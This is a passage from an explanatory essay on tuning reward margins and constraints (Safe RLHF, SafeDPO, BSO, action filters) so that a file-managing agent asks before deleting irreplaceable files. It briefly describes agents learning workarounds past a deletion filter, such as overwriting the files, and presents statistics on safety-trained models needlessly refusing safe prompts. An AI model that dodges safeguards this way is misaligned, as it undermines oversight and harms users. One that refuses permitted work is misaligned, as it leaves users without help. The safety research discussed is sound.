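Xu and Kankanhalli proved that strong preferences make other predictions fragile when they involve options that judges never compared directly. How much this matters depends on β, because the result applies only when agreement is extreme. A margin of 0.46 corresponds to only 61% agreement, but at β = 1 the developer would need a margin of 9.2, which is well within the extreme range. Lowering β would avoid such large margins but make every other near-tie more sensitive. The developer can compare the important alternatives directly and can also add the safety margin as a separate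 term, so that it doesn't distort the scores of unrelated responses.

**Margins may not carry over to new situations.** A reward model can learn a wide margin for folders called "Family photos" and a tiny one for the same pictures in a folder called "temp2". *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) trains an emotional-support system with a penalty for unsafe responses to users at high risk. In theory, the developer can widen the gap between safe and unsafe responses as much as they like by raising the penalty, but after training, the safe responses had a positive advantage in 90.8% of high-risk samples. The paper treats the penalty as a motivation for the design and doesn't claim a worst-case guarantee.

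A developer can reduce this risk by auditing requests that differ from the training data in wording, file type and software. But an audit can't cover situations that no one has thought of, so the objection still partly stands. This limitation is the best reason to have a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the reward.

**Wide margins against harm can produce needless refusals.** Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand. In the weaker version, an ideal response scored 2 points more than one with disallowed content, and in the stronger version 20 points more. Medium-sized policies gave these results:

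| Rule-based reward | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set weights, gap of 2 | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set weights, gap of 20 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The paper's table seems to have these two column headings swapped, so the figures here follow its text.)

A developer can respond by enforcing margins against both unsafe actions and needless caution. The rules in this experiment also penalize refusing a safe request. When Mu and colleagues added the fitted rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human comparisons, the share of safe requests answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, while the share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. For the disk agent, one margin could favor asking about the photographs and another could favor deleting image previews without asking, but this works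 only if the reward model can distinguish the two folders.

### Separate safety constraints

A developer can set a limit on harm and let training find the margin that meets it, instead of choosing the margin directly. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy maximizes the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score. Training raises λ when the average harm score is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. On the disk request, λ times the difference in harm scores acts as an extra margin for asking.

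The limit usually applies to the average, so an agent can meet it and still cause rare disasters. For example, if asking has a cost of −1, deleting the photographs has a cost of 9 and the limit is zero, an agent that deletes them one time in ten meets the limit exactly. The cost model can also have near-ties. If the people who labeled harm didn't know about the missing backup, asking and deleting may have almost the same cost, and raising λ won't do much to separate them.

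SafeDPO trains without a separate cost model, using helpfulness comparisons in which each response is also labeled safe or unsafe. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method reverses the preference, and if both responses are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then runs DPO on the remaining pairs, adding a target margin only when one response is safe and the other is unsafe.

Kim and colleagues tried target margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the share of harmless responses was high at every one, including zero. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful. Adding the same margins to ordinary DPO, without swapping or dropping pairs, produced a model that wasn't nearly as safe. In this experiment, correcting the direction of the labels mattered much more than the size of the margin.

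They also tested the methods on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous:

| Method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in stages | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

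SafeDPO removed all the harmful responses but refused 31 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Five people judged responses to 100 questions from the main dataset and rated the two methods about equal, with safety scores of 0.94 and 0.93 and helpfulness scores of 0.50 each. The model both methods started from scored 0.43 on safety and 0.87 on helpfulness. The tables don't report the spread across seeds, so they don't show how stable either method is.

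*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that SafeDPO's margin follows from subtracting a penalty C from the reward of unsafe responses. Under the ideal policy, this multiplies the odds of an unsafe response against a safe one by exp(−C/β), so C plays the same role as the required margin. A very large C makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues also swap and drop pairs, then train with a moderate C. When pairs of unsafe responses are dropped, an agent's policy learns nothing about which of two harmful actions is less bad.

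### Rules outside the reward

A rule outside the reward can block an unsafe action, rather than just making it less likely as a rule in the reward does. For example, the software that runs the disk agent could refuse to delete any file that has no other copy until the user confirms. This rule works the same way whatever the seed, β or the reward margin.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that systems that manage computer networks use human preferences for matters of judgment, such as the quality of an explanation, and enforce hard limits with formal methods, such as a filter that checks each action before the system carries it out.

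Like the written rules that can settle flagged choices, such a filter needs a condition that software can check. An agent may still cause the same harm in a way the filter doesn't cover, such as overwriting the photographs instead of deleting them. Training may even teach the agent to find these workarounds if the reward still favors getting rid of the files, whereas a reward that favors asking by a wide margin removes that incentive.

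The two safeguards therefore work better together. If the agent tries to delete irreplaceable files once in 10,000 requests and the filter misses one attempt in 100, the files are lost once in a million requests, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, because a backup record that wrongly lists a second copy could mislead both the agent and the filter.

### Which choices qualify, and who decides

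A choice is a good candidate for an enforced margin when the wrong behavior could cause serious harm that is hard to undo and informed people would agree on the right behavior. The developer must also be able to recognize the situation during training. Deleting the only copy of someone's files, sending a large payment without approval, and revealing a patient's records to a stranger all qualify. Choosing a cat's name doesn't, because nothing serious depends on it. The video-game prompt about overthrowing a government has higher stakes, but annotators disagreed about it, and a wide margin would impose one side's answer without settling the disagreement.

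The list of safety-critical choices should stay short because every entry needs checked labels, an audit and a matching set of safe cases to catch needless refusals. If a developer declares thousands of choices critical, nobody will examine most of them carefully, and mistaken entries will get the same wide margins as correct ones.

Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond. They don't cover how to reach that agreement, but it determines what the margins enforce. Leaving these decisions to annotators can go wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, some favored responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

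The developer can measure margins and β, but doctors know more about which medical errors are dangerous, and the user may be the only one who knows that a folder matters. When the harm falls on people who never agreed to use the system, regulators or other outside bodies should have a say in what is acceptable, as well as the company.

Someone also has to choose p, because comparisons can't supply it. If an agent handles a million requests a year about irreplaceable files, a limit of one in 10,000 allows about 100 losses a year, and a limit of one in a million allows one. At β = 0.05, the stricter limit adds only 0.23 to the required margin. Its main drawback is any extra interruptions for users whose files were replaceable, so the people who might lose files and the people who would have to answer the questions should both help choose p.
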